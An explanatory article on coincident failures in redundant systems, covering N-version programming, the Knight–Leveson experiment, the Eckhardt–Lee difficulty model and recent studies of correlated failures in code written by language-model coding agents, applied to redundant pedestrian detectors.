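# Coincident Failure Models and Independently Sourced Training Data

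## What is a coincident failure, and why source training data twice?

A coincident failure happens when two or more components that do the same job fail on the same input. The term comes from the engineering of redundant systems, which have extra components so that losing one does no harm. Redundancy has long been used to protect against parts that wear out or break, but its value against design mistakes is harder to establish. Software engineers have studied since the 1980s how much safety a second, separately written program adds. The same question now arises for machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes largely from collected examples, because it is uncertain whether two models trained on separately gathered data would make their mistakes on different inputs.

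### A pedestrian detector with two channels

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. A trained model draws a box around each object it detects in images of the road and gives the box a class and a confidence score. The car brakes if a pedestrian is in the way. Suppose an engineer adds a second trained detector with its own camera and connects the brakes so that either detector can trigger them. Each detector is then a *version*, one of several implementations of the same function, and each detector together with its camera forms a *channel*.

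A *demand* is one situation to which the system must respond correctly, such as a child stepping out between two parked cars at dusk. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, define the term to include how the situation unfolds, so one demand covers a whole sequence of sensor readings. Some demands are more common than others, and the *demand profile* is the probability distribution of demands in operation. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that a version fails on a demand drawn from that profile. It equals the total probability of all the demands on which the version fails, but nobody has a complete list of those demands, so engineers estimate the pfd from tests.

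A finished program that fails on a demand will fail again on exactly the same demand. Failure is a matter of chance only because nobody can predict which demand comes next. A pfd therefore depends on both the version and its environment. A detector that performs well in a sunny city may have a much worse pfd in a place with long, dark winters, even though the detector is the same.

Since either detector can apply the brakes, the car misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do. Engineers call this a *1-out-of-2 system*. But a false alarm from either detector makes the car brake for nothing, and the vehicle behind may run into it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the automotive standard ISO 21448 treats unintended braking as a hazard in its own right.

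Majority voting is the usual compromise. With three channels, the car brakes when at least two report a pedestrian, so a false alarm or a miss in a single channel has no effect. However, the car fails to brake if any two channels miss the same pedestrian, and there are three pairs that could do so. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, consider rules that accept a detection from any version, from at least half of them, or only from all of them. No rule can recover an error that every version makes, so the share of objects that at least one version handles correctly is a ceiling on what any voting scheme can achieve.

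The 1-out-of-2 system is the simplest arrangement in which coincident failures matter, and Littlewood and colleagues argue that we must deal with it before we can usefully analyse more complicated ones.

### From identical copies to separately written programs

The cheapest way to add a second channel is to copy the first. A copy helps if a camera breaks or a chip burns out, because such faults often affect only one unit. It doesn't guarantee protection against a design fault, because the copy has the same fault, and a demand that triggers it in one channel will trigger it in the other.

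Littlewood and colleagues record a partial exception. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two loosely coupled copies of the same software, and this arrangement tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures occurred only when a machine was in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. A model that misses pedestrians in dark clothing has a different sort of fault, and a copy running a few milliseconds behind is likely to miss them too.

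Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in the 1970s to address this problem. Several teams write a program for the same specification without talking to one another. The programs run side by side, and a voting rule or some other mechanism determines the output. The reasoning is that people who work separately will not all make the same mistake. Long before, Charles Babbage recommended giving the same calculation to two human computers.

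*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection among the early applications of design diversity. Boeing decided against the method for its 777, partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Isolating teams to keep their faults separate can therefore introduce new faults.

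Bishop distinguishes two assumptions behind the method. The weaker one is that separate teams will produce different faults, which should make coincident failures less likely. The much stronger one is that the failures will be statistically independent, so the probability of both programs failing is the product of their individual probabilities. The weaker assumption can hold without the stronger one, because two different faults may cause failures on the same demand.

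### What independence would buy

If two channels each have a pfd of 10⁻³, each fails on about a thousand of every million demands. If their failures are independent, the second channel fails on one in a thousand of the demands on which the first fails. Both therefore fail on about one demand in a million, which gives the pair a pfd of 10⁻⁶.

The two individual figures do not guarantee this result. The two sets of a thousand failures could be identical, in which case the second channel adds nothing, or they could have no failures in common. If they share a hundred demands, the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, which is ten times better than one channel alone but a hundred times worse than the product of the two figures. The pair's pfd depends on the size of the overlap, which tests of each channel by itself do not reveal.

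The multiplication is attractive because very low failure probabilities take so much testing to demonstrate directly. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was originally required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The regulator eventually accepted 10⁻³, and even that takes about 4,600 failure-free test demands to support with 99% confidence. Road vehicles are a harder case. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers. The most favourable estimate was 1.5 trillion, which fell to 52.2 million with two independent subsystems, each tested separately.

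Developers of real vehicles have made the same argument. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose three separately engineered sensing subsystems with majority voting. They assume that the probability of two subsystems making the same type of error together is at most *c* times the product of their separate probabilities, for some constant *c*, which is a weaker condition than perfect independence. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and reports a nonexistent danger with probability at most *p*, then the majority vote makes either error with probability at most 6*cp*². For a target error probability of 10⁻⁹, about 10⁵ test examples would then be enough, instead of 10⁹.

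The whole saving depends on *c* being small. They argue from physics that it is, because bad weather degrades a camera but not a radar, while stray metal objects confuse a radar but not a camera. That argument is plausible for those two sensors, but it doesn't apply to two camera-based models that differ only in their training data.

Software experiments also give good reason for caution. The Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986 rejected the hypothesis that 27 separately written programs failed independently, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) rejected it again for programs written by AI systems. Voting still reduced failures on average in both cases. *Diversity*, a research overview from the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, concludes that one cannot expect two channels, each with a failure probability of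 10⁻³, to make a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

### Where a trained component gets its behaviour

A trained detector learns to recognise pedestrians from example images, without anyone writing the rule it uses. Developers collect many images, and people or software give each one a *label*, which for this task is a box around every pedestrian. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs on those images closely match the labels. If training succeeds, the model also gives correct outputs on images outside the collection.

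Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument for this kind of component. The developers first write requirements for the data, based on what the component must do to be safe. They then assemble *development data* for training the model, *internal test data* for assessing it during development, and *verification data* for a final test. The verification data must not have influenced the training, since a model can do well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones.

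Labelling is slow. Gottschalk and colleagues put the time at a couple of minutes for an image that needs only boxes and up to 90 minutes for one where the annotator must outline everything. A developer who wants two channels therefore has an obvious reason to train both on the same data.

Gaps and errors in training data can act as design faults. If the collection contains almost no wheelchair users, or the labelling instructions exclude anyone more than half hidden behind a car, a model trained on it may well miss such people on the road. A second model trained on the same data may miss them too, even if its internal structure is quite different, because both models learned from data with the same omissions. Sourcing training data separately is an attempt to reduce these shared failures, as separate programming teams were supposed to do for software.

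"Independently sourced" can mean several things, however. One developer might send different vehicles to different cities, with different cameras and in different seasons. Another might buy data from two vendors, and a third might have two groups label the same images under separate instructions. Independence in one respect does not guarantee it in another, since two vendors could film the same streets or send their images to the same labelling firm. A developer could also shuffle one large collection and cut it in half, so that the two models have no training images in common even though every image was collected and labelled in the same way. The two halves would then share a *sourcing recipe*, which is the full procedure for collecting, selecting and labelling a training set.

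### Three meanings of "independent"

Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "independent". *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), for instance, describes a system in which "three independent models generate independent predictions". The word could refer there either to how the models were made or to how they behave.

**Separate development** means that people work apart, as when two programming teams do not communicate or two data suppliers share no images or annotators. An auditor can at least partly check this. The separation is seldom complete. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when one team finds an error in a common specification, the project managers may send the correction to every team. Two labelling firms that work from the same written instructions are linked in a similar way.

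**Independence on a given demand** is a statement about probability, and it takes a moment to see where the probability comes from. Fix one demand, *x*. Once two versions exist, each either fails on *x* or does not. Before the work begins, though, nobody knows which versions will result, and each development process has some chance of producing one that fails on *x*. Independence on that demand means

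P(both fail on *x*) = P(A fails on *x*) × P(B fails on *x*).

In other words, learning that A failed on this demand would not change the estimated probability that B also fails on it. Separate development is a reason to believe this, but not proof.

**Independence over the demand profile** is what the calculation of 10⁻⁶ requires. Here the demand is unknown and drawn at random from operation, and the condition is

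P(both fail) = pfd of A × pfd of B.

The equation for a single demand can hold for every *x* even if the equation for the whole profile does not. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that versions drawn independently from one development process fail together more often than this product predicts whenever some demands are harder than others.

A contract with two data suppliers can guarantee only separate development, but the pedestrian's safety depends on how often both detectors fail in the same situation. The question is therefore whether, and how much, collecting and labelling training data in deliberately different ways makes models fail on different demands. For a system that relies on two trained channels, the answer determines what the developer may write in the *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

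## Did independently written programs fail independently?

Early users of N-version programming could have teams work separately, and they generally assumed that the resulting programs would fail independently. The first experiments did not test that assumption. In two of them, the researchers counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could have missed any mistake that both versions made. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), designed an experiment to test independence statistically.

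### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

Students in advanced computer science classes each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The task, called the Launch Interceptor problem, came from an aerospace company. The program receives simulated radar reflections as points on a plane and decides whether they come from a threat that justifies launching an interceptor. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers using rules that are also part of the input. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

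The Research Triangle Institute had used the problem in an earlier study and found ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them, so that unclear wording would be less likely to cause shared failures. They also gave every student a function for comparing decimal numbers to limited precision, because two correct programs can produce slightly different decimals if they do the arithmetic in a different order.

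The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. They could consult any textbook, since commercial teams would do the same.

Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program. A common test would have removed the same faults from every version and made their failures look less alike than they were.

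Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, the *gold program*, which had already been through several million tests. A version counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's. This method cannot detect a mistake that all 28 programs share, but such a mistake would make the versions even less independent than the results suggest.

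### Counting the coincident failures

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed on 9,656 of the million. The coincident failures were the surprise:

| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
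| **Two or more** | **1,255** |

To judge whether 1,255 is a large number, we need to know how many coincident failures chance alone would produce. The *null hypothesis*, the assumption under test, is that the versions fail independently over the demand profile. Let *p*₁ be the share of tests on which version 1 failed, *p*₂ the share for version 2, and so on. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that no version fails on a random test is

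P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is a sum of 27 terms, one for each version, and each term is the probability that this version fails while the other 26 succeed. Whatever remains is the probability of a coincident failure:

P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

In *n* tests, the expected number of coincident failures is *n*P₂₊. The *z statistic* measures how far the observed number *K* lies from that expectation, in standard deviations:

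*z* = (*K* − *n*P₂₊) / √(*n*P₂₊(1 − P₂₊)).

The individual failure rates give an expected count of between 126 and 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was ten times the expected one, and *z* was 100.51, when 2.6 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the formula relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when failures are very rare. The gap is so wide, however, that a more exact method would lead to the same conclusion.

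The total understates how unusual the larger coincidences were. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one test in a million, but they did so on 704 tests.

### What the shared faults looked like

Several conditions require the program to compare two angles, and one of the shared faults came from some students comparing the cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic because the cosine decreases as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees. But the cosine changes very little near either end of that range, so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. For example, the cosines of 0.01 and 0.05 degrees both round to 1.000000.

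Another fault involved three points on a straight line. The angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and some students forgot the 180-degree case.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their underlying faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made errors that seemed unrelated, yet their programs failed on the same inputs. The paper suggested that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. It doubted that small changes to how the programs were developed would have helped much.

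Physical separation did not make the failures independent either. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. In one case, failures were correlated between a program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming and one by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

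### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that N-version programming is a disciplined development process, and that Knight and Leveson had used only a casual version of it, with classroom programmers and too little testing.

Knight and Leveson replied that students had written the programs in all of these experiments, including those at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Avizienis worked. Their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in the only UCLA experiment with a published average. They conceded that the comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The 200 acceptance tests were in addition to any testing the students had done themselves.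 A separate study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics also said that UCLA had obtained different results. In an experiment there, researchers removed 82 faults from six flight-control programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a voting system compares outputs and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ than the six-page specification that the Launch Interceptor students received.

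Another disagreement was over what counts as a system failure. Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors, since otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is required has also failed. Both positions are reasonable, but for different systems. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed, which is safe because a train can stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

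The best evidence against the critics came from NASA, which paid for 20 programs from four universities, all for an instrument that estimates a vehicle's acceleration from several sensors. The development method was close to the one UCLA favoured, and Kelly himself took part in the analysis. David Eckhardt and colleagues reported the work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), and they also rejected independence.

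Bishop raises a more technical concern, which he calls *error masking*, about the Launch Interceptor problem. The program often combines two conditions with "or". If the second condition is true, the result is true whatever the first one is, so an error in the first is visible only when the second is false. Since all versions receive the same input, errors in different versions tend to be hidden and exposed at the same times, which makes the visible failures coincide even if the underlying errors are independent. Bishop estimates that masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred in this task, so it could in principle account for a tenfold excess.

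That is a good reason not to treat the factor of ten as typical. It does not justify the independence assumption, because masking occurs to some extent in all programs, and the NASA application produced dependent failures even though it had little room for masking.

### How much did voting help?

Redundancy can reduce failures even when programs do not fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs with majority voting, an improvement of roughly 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on only about one test in a million, less than a thirtieth of the observed rate.

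Estimates of the gain from later experiments vary widely, sometimes for the same programs. For the NASA experiment, Bishop reports that the average trio failed only a quarter as often as a single version, while figures that Knight and Leveson cite imply a factor of 30. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), use a statistical model to estimate a factor of 80 to 330.

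The NASA trios also varied widely around the average. According to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of them masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while 10% reduced failures by a fifth or less. A developer who builds one trio does not know which kind it is. Bishop also describes a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell in which the average trio was about 13 times more reliable than a single version, or 58 times when the voter could also correct errors in the versions' internal results. He attributes this mainly to better programs with fewer shared faults. The critics were therefore partly right, because a careful process does make redundancy more effective.

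Cai and colleagues obtained the most favourable result. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the sensor application that NASA had used, but with a corrected specification. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 final tests. There were only 57 coincident failures, all involving the same poorly written program. Cai and colleagues conclude that three versions are 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one. This estimate is too high because they divide the 57 failures by the number of possible trios, even though each pair of programs that failed together belongs to 32 different trios. Correcting for this still gives a large improvement, of about 450 times.

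In the Hong Kong data, the total also hides large differences between pairs of programs. The individual failure counts imply about 63 coincident failures under independence, close to the 57 observed. But one pair failed together 25 times when about 8 were expected, and another never failed together when about 17 were expected, so the excess and the shortfall nearly cancel out. Four faulty programs are too few to say much about independence in general. Littlewood and colleagues give a fair summary of the evidence: design diversity can be expected to increase reliability, but there is no agreement on how much.

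### The same experiment with coding agents

The cost of hiring programmers limited all these experiments. Language models have removed most of that cost, and in 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the Launch Interceptor experiment with *coding agents*, language models with software that lets them write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) to produce 69 programs from the original specification. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance test were then run on a million random inputs. Unlike the students, the agents were not allowed to fix programs that failed the acceptance test.

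| Per million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 126–127 | 115.36 |
| Mean failures, single version | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Mean failures, three versions with voting | about 40 | 130.99 |

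The *z* statistic was 29.20, again strong evidence against independence. The average trio of agent-written programs failed about three times as often as the average trio of student programs, even though the individual agent programs were better. So the agents' failures may not be less dependent than the students', although the observed count was only 3.7 times the expected count for the agents, compared with ten times for the students.

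The reason is that the count gives the same weight to a test that two versions fail as to one that a dozen fail. The 21 agent programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three versions cannot help when two of them have the same fault.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Three of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake affected two of them. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead computed the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle with three acute angles, but the circumcircle can be much larger for a long, flat triangle. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while their circumcircle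 has a radius of 13. If the radius in the input is 8, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

A smaller group of failures involved the limited-precision comparison function. Some programs compared an angle with a threshold, and others made the equivalent comparison with the angle on the other side. The two comparisons are the same in exact arithmetic, but the function can give different answers for them. The students who compared cosines in 1986 ran into the same kind of problem.

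Changing the programming language made little difference. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs written in different languages and 63% of pairs written in the same language. Changing the agent system had a similar effect, with 55% for different systems and 65% for the same one. The mistake is in the geometry, so an agent can choose the wrong circle whether it writes in Pascal or Rust.

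Voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99, but much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program. The worst version produced more than half of all the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting still protects against an unusually bad version, since the worst trio failed on only 419 inputs. But none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a developer who had chosen Codex would have done better than the average trio.

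### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single task can be unrepresentative, especially one with as much error masking as the Launch Interceptor problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) is a much broader study. It used 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages. One prompt simply asked for a solution, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for something unconventional. Each combination of model, language and prompt produced five programs per problem. The researchers discarded about 41% of the programs because they failed a basic screening test.

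They then compared the remaining programs in pairs. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests, the other fails *F*₂, and their failures are independent, they will share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For example, programs that fail four and five of ten tests should share two failures on average. This comparison accounts for each program's failure rate, so two bad programs do not count as dependent merely because both fail often.

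On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts, compared with 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The method assumes that every test is equally hard, so some of the excess arises because most programs fail certain tests. The result is just as relevant to redundancy, because a voting system fails on a hard input regardless of why its versions failed together.

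Nogueira and colleagues also compared the improvement from voting with the improvement the same programs would have delivered if their failures had been independent. Voting achieved 43% of that theoretical improvement with three versions and 44% with five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

Using different models helped most. Trios from different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 27% for trios from a single model. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped, so asking a model to be unconventional is a poor substitute for using a different model. Groups of five built from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models with the least correlated failures, achieved 69% of the possible gain. Even the most reliable pair of models, however, had a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone.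 Redundancy usually improves on the average version, but a developer who can identify the best version may gain nothing by adding weaker ones.

The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Brilliant and colleagues had instead found different faults that caused failures on the same inputs. A set of programs can therefore seem more or less diverse depending on whether one examines the code or the failures, and a redundant system needs its programs to fail on different inputs.

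Language models also have overlapping training data, an influence that is difficult to remove. Ron and colleagues list it as a possible cause of common failures, and treat it as the counterpart of the shared university curriculum in 1986. Nogueira and colleagues consider whether their models had already seen the contest problems, which date from 2021. They argue that memorised solutions would be correct and so could not produce shared failures. This is convincing for memorised answers, but models trained on much of the same code could also have learned to make the same mistakes. Neither study separates the effect of shared training data from the difficulty of the problems.

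Two findings matter for trained components. Knight and Leveson, the NASA group and both 2026 studies rejected the assumption that separately developed versions fail independently, so multiplying the versions' failure rates underestimates how often they fail together. In all four cases, however, the average voting system was still more reliable than the average single version.

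## Why does independent development still give correlated failures?

The students in the Launch Interceptor experiment worked apart, yet their programs failed together ten times as often as chance would explain. One possible reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so different people tend to go wrong in the same places. Knight and Leveson found a hint of this when they asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble and got surprisingly similar answers. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a mathematical model in which differences in difficulty are enough to make failures coincide, even if the programmers have no influence on one another.

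### From one version to a population of versions

Take a finished version first. Its *score function* *v*(*x*) equals 1 if the version fails on demand *x* and 0 if it responds correctly. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability of demand *x* under the demand profile, the version's pfd can be written as

pfd = Σ *Q*(*x*) *v*(*x*).

The model also treats developing a version as drawing a program at random from all those a team might write for the task, each with some probability of being written. Eckhardt and Lee suggest picturing these programs either as the work of a real population of programmers who could do the job or as the results of running the same project many times.

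The *difficulty function* θ(*x*) is the probability that a version drawn in this way fails on demand *x*. If a thousand teams worked under the same conditions and 30 of their programs failed on *x*, then θ(*x*) would be about 0.03. Eckhardt and Lee call this the "intensity of coincident errors". It depends on the development process as well as the demand, because a different process would change how likely each program is to be written.

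Averaging θ over the demand profile gives the mean pfd of a single version:

E[θ(*X*)] = Σ *Q*(*x*) θ(*x*).

The capital *X* stands for a demand that nobody knows yet, and E means the average, with each demand weighted by its probability.

### Why the variance appears

Now draw two versions from the same population. The model makes the *independent sampling assumption*, which is that producing one version has no influence on producing the other. For any particular demand, the probability that both versions fail is then

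P(both fail on *x*) = θ(*x*) × θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)².

This assumption of independence on a given demand is generous. Littlewood and colleagues remark that supporters of design diversity might consider it an ideal that no real project can reach.

In operation the demand is unknown, so we have to average over the demand profile. The probability that both versions fail is E[θ(*X*)²], the average of the squares. Multiplying the two mean pfds gives E[θ(*X*)]², the square of the average. The gap between them is the *variance* of θ, which measures how widely the difficulty is spread around its mean:

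Var[θ(*X*)] = E[θ(*X*)²] − E[θ(*X*)]².

Rearranging this gives the central result of the Eckhardt–Lee model:

**P(both fail) = E[θ(*X*)]² + Var[θ(*X*)].**

A variance is never negative, so the product of the mean pfds can only be equal to the true average or too low.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time, and multiplying these probabilities gives 0.25 for two tails. The correct figure is 0.26, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because both coins respond to the same condition even though neither affects the other.

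The variance is zero only if θ has the same value for every demand that has a chance of occurring. Eckhardt and Lee therefore prove that versions drawn from one process fail independently, on average, if and only if difficulty is constant. This is implausible for any real task. If every version handles some demands correctly, θ is zero for those demands, so independence requires it to be zero for all the others too, which means the versions would have to be perfect. Anyone who multiplies two pfds to get the pfd of a pair is implicitly assuming that all demands are equally difficult.

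Failures can be correlated even when every demand is fairly easy. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, versions fail only on one demand in 100,000, and only 5% of versions fail on each such demand. The mean pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so if failures were independent, a pair would fail together with probability 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. The model gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 100,000 times higher. By contrast, if every demand had the same 30% chance of causing a randomly chosen version to fail, the versions would be very unreliable but their failures would be independent.

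### One failure is evidence of a hard demand

The same result can be written as a statement about the second channel. Dividing the probability that both versions fail by the probability that the first one does gives

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ(*X*)] + Var[θ(*X*)] / E[θ(*X*)],

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the second version's ordinary chance of failing. The other term is the additional risk that comes from knowing about the first failure.

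Failures can be independent on every single demand and still be correlated in operation, because some demands are more difficult than others. Suppose the first of two pedestrian detectors misses someone, and we know nothing else about the scene. The miss makes it more likely that the scene is difficult, perhaps because it is dark or the person is half hidden. The second detector faces the same scene, so our estimate of its chance of failing goes up. If we had already known exactly what the scene was, the first miss would have added no information about its difficulty, and under the independent sampling assumption our estimate for the second detector would not have changed.

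The same argument is more familiar when applied to a single program. If a program of unknown quality fails on one demand, we expect it to do worse than average on the next, because it is probably a bad program. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that the model treats the choice of program and the choice of demand in the same way, so a program's failure on a demand also raises our estimate of how hard that demand is.

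### An example with five demands

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with only five possible demands and four possible programs. A dash means the program responds correctly.

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ | *x*₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demand | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | – | fails | – | fails | – |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | – | – | fails | fails | – |
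| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | – | – | fails | fails | – |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | – | – | – | – | fails |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of a demand is the total probability of the programs that fail on it. For *x*₃ these are programs 2 and 3, so θ is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Weighting each difficulty by the probability of its demand gives a mean pfd of

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058.

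For a 1-out-of-2 system, we square each difficulty before weighting it, which gives a pfd of 0.0037. The second channel prevents only about a third of the failures. If the channels failed independently, the pfd would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, less than a hundredth of the true figure.

The conditional formula explains why the second channel adds so little protection. On a random demand, its chance of failing is 0.58%. If the first channel has failed, the demand can't be *x*₁, and there is a 96% probability that it is *x*₃ or *x*₄. Most programs fail on those two, so the second channel's chance of failing rises to 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%.

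### How much did difficulty vary in the Launch Interceptor experiment?

The counts in Knight and Leveson's tables are enough to estimate the model's averages for a real task. The estimate below is a new calculation from those counts. It treats the 27 programs as draws from one population and the million test inputs as a sample of the demand profile. Knight and Leveson generated those inputs to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use.

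The programs failed 18,962 times, which gives a mean pfd of about 7.0 × 10⁻⁴. To measure joint failures, we count the pairs of programs that failed on the same test. A test that two programs fail adds one pair, a test that three fail adds three, and a test that eight fail adds 28. The 1,255 coincident failures give 4,550 pairs in total. There are 351 ways to choose two programs from 27, so the average pair failed together on about 13 tests in a million.

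| Launch Interceptor programs, 1986 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean pfd of one version | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean pfd of a 1-out-of-2 pair | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean product of the two versions' pfds | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance that a second version fails, given that the first has | 1.8% |

The average pair failed about 36 times as often as multiplying failure rates would predict. The tenfold excess reported in 1986 is smaller because it counted each test once, no matter how many versions failed it. The average pair still failed only about 1/54 as often as a single version, because the second program was right on roughly 98% of the tests the first one failed.

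The estimates also imply that the standard deviation of θ was about 0.0035, five times its mean. Difficulty was very uneven, with no failures on 98% of the tests and eight of the 27 versions failing on each of the two hardest. The error masking that Bishop described probably caused part of this unevenness, since θ is higher for inputs that expose mistakes in many versions at once.

These figures depend heavily on a few programs, because the worst one produced half of all the failures. They describe one experiment, so neither 36 nor 54 is suitable as a standard correction factor.

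### When more versions make a voting system worse

With majority voting among an odd number *N* of versions, the system fails on a demand when at least *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 versions do. If θ is the difficulty of that demand, the number of failing versions follows the same distribution as the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. Averaging over demands gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula for the mean pfd of the system:

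P*ₙ* = E[ Σ C(*N*, *k*) θ(*X*)*ᵏ* (1 − θ(*X*))*ᴺ*⁻*ᵏ* ], with *k* running from *m* to *N*.

Here C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* versions fail. For three versions, the bracketed expression simplifies to 3θ² − 2θ³.

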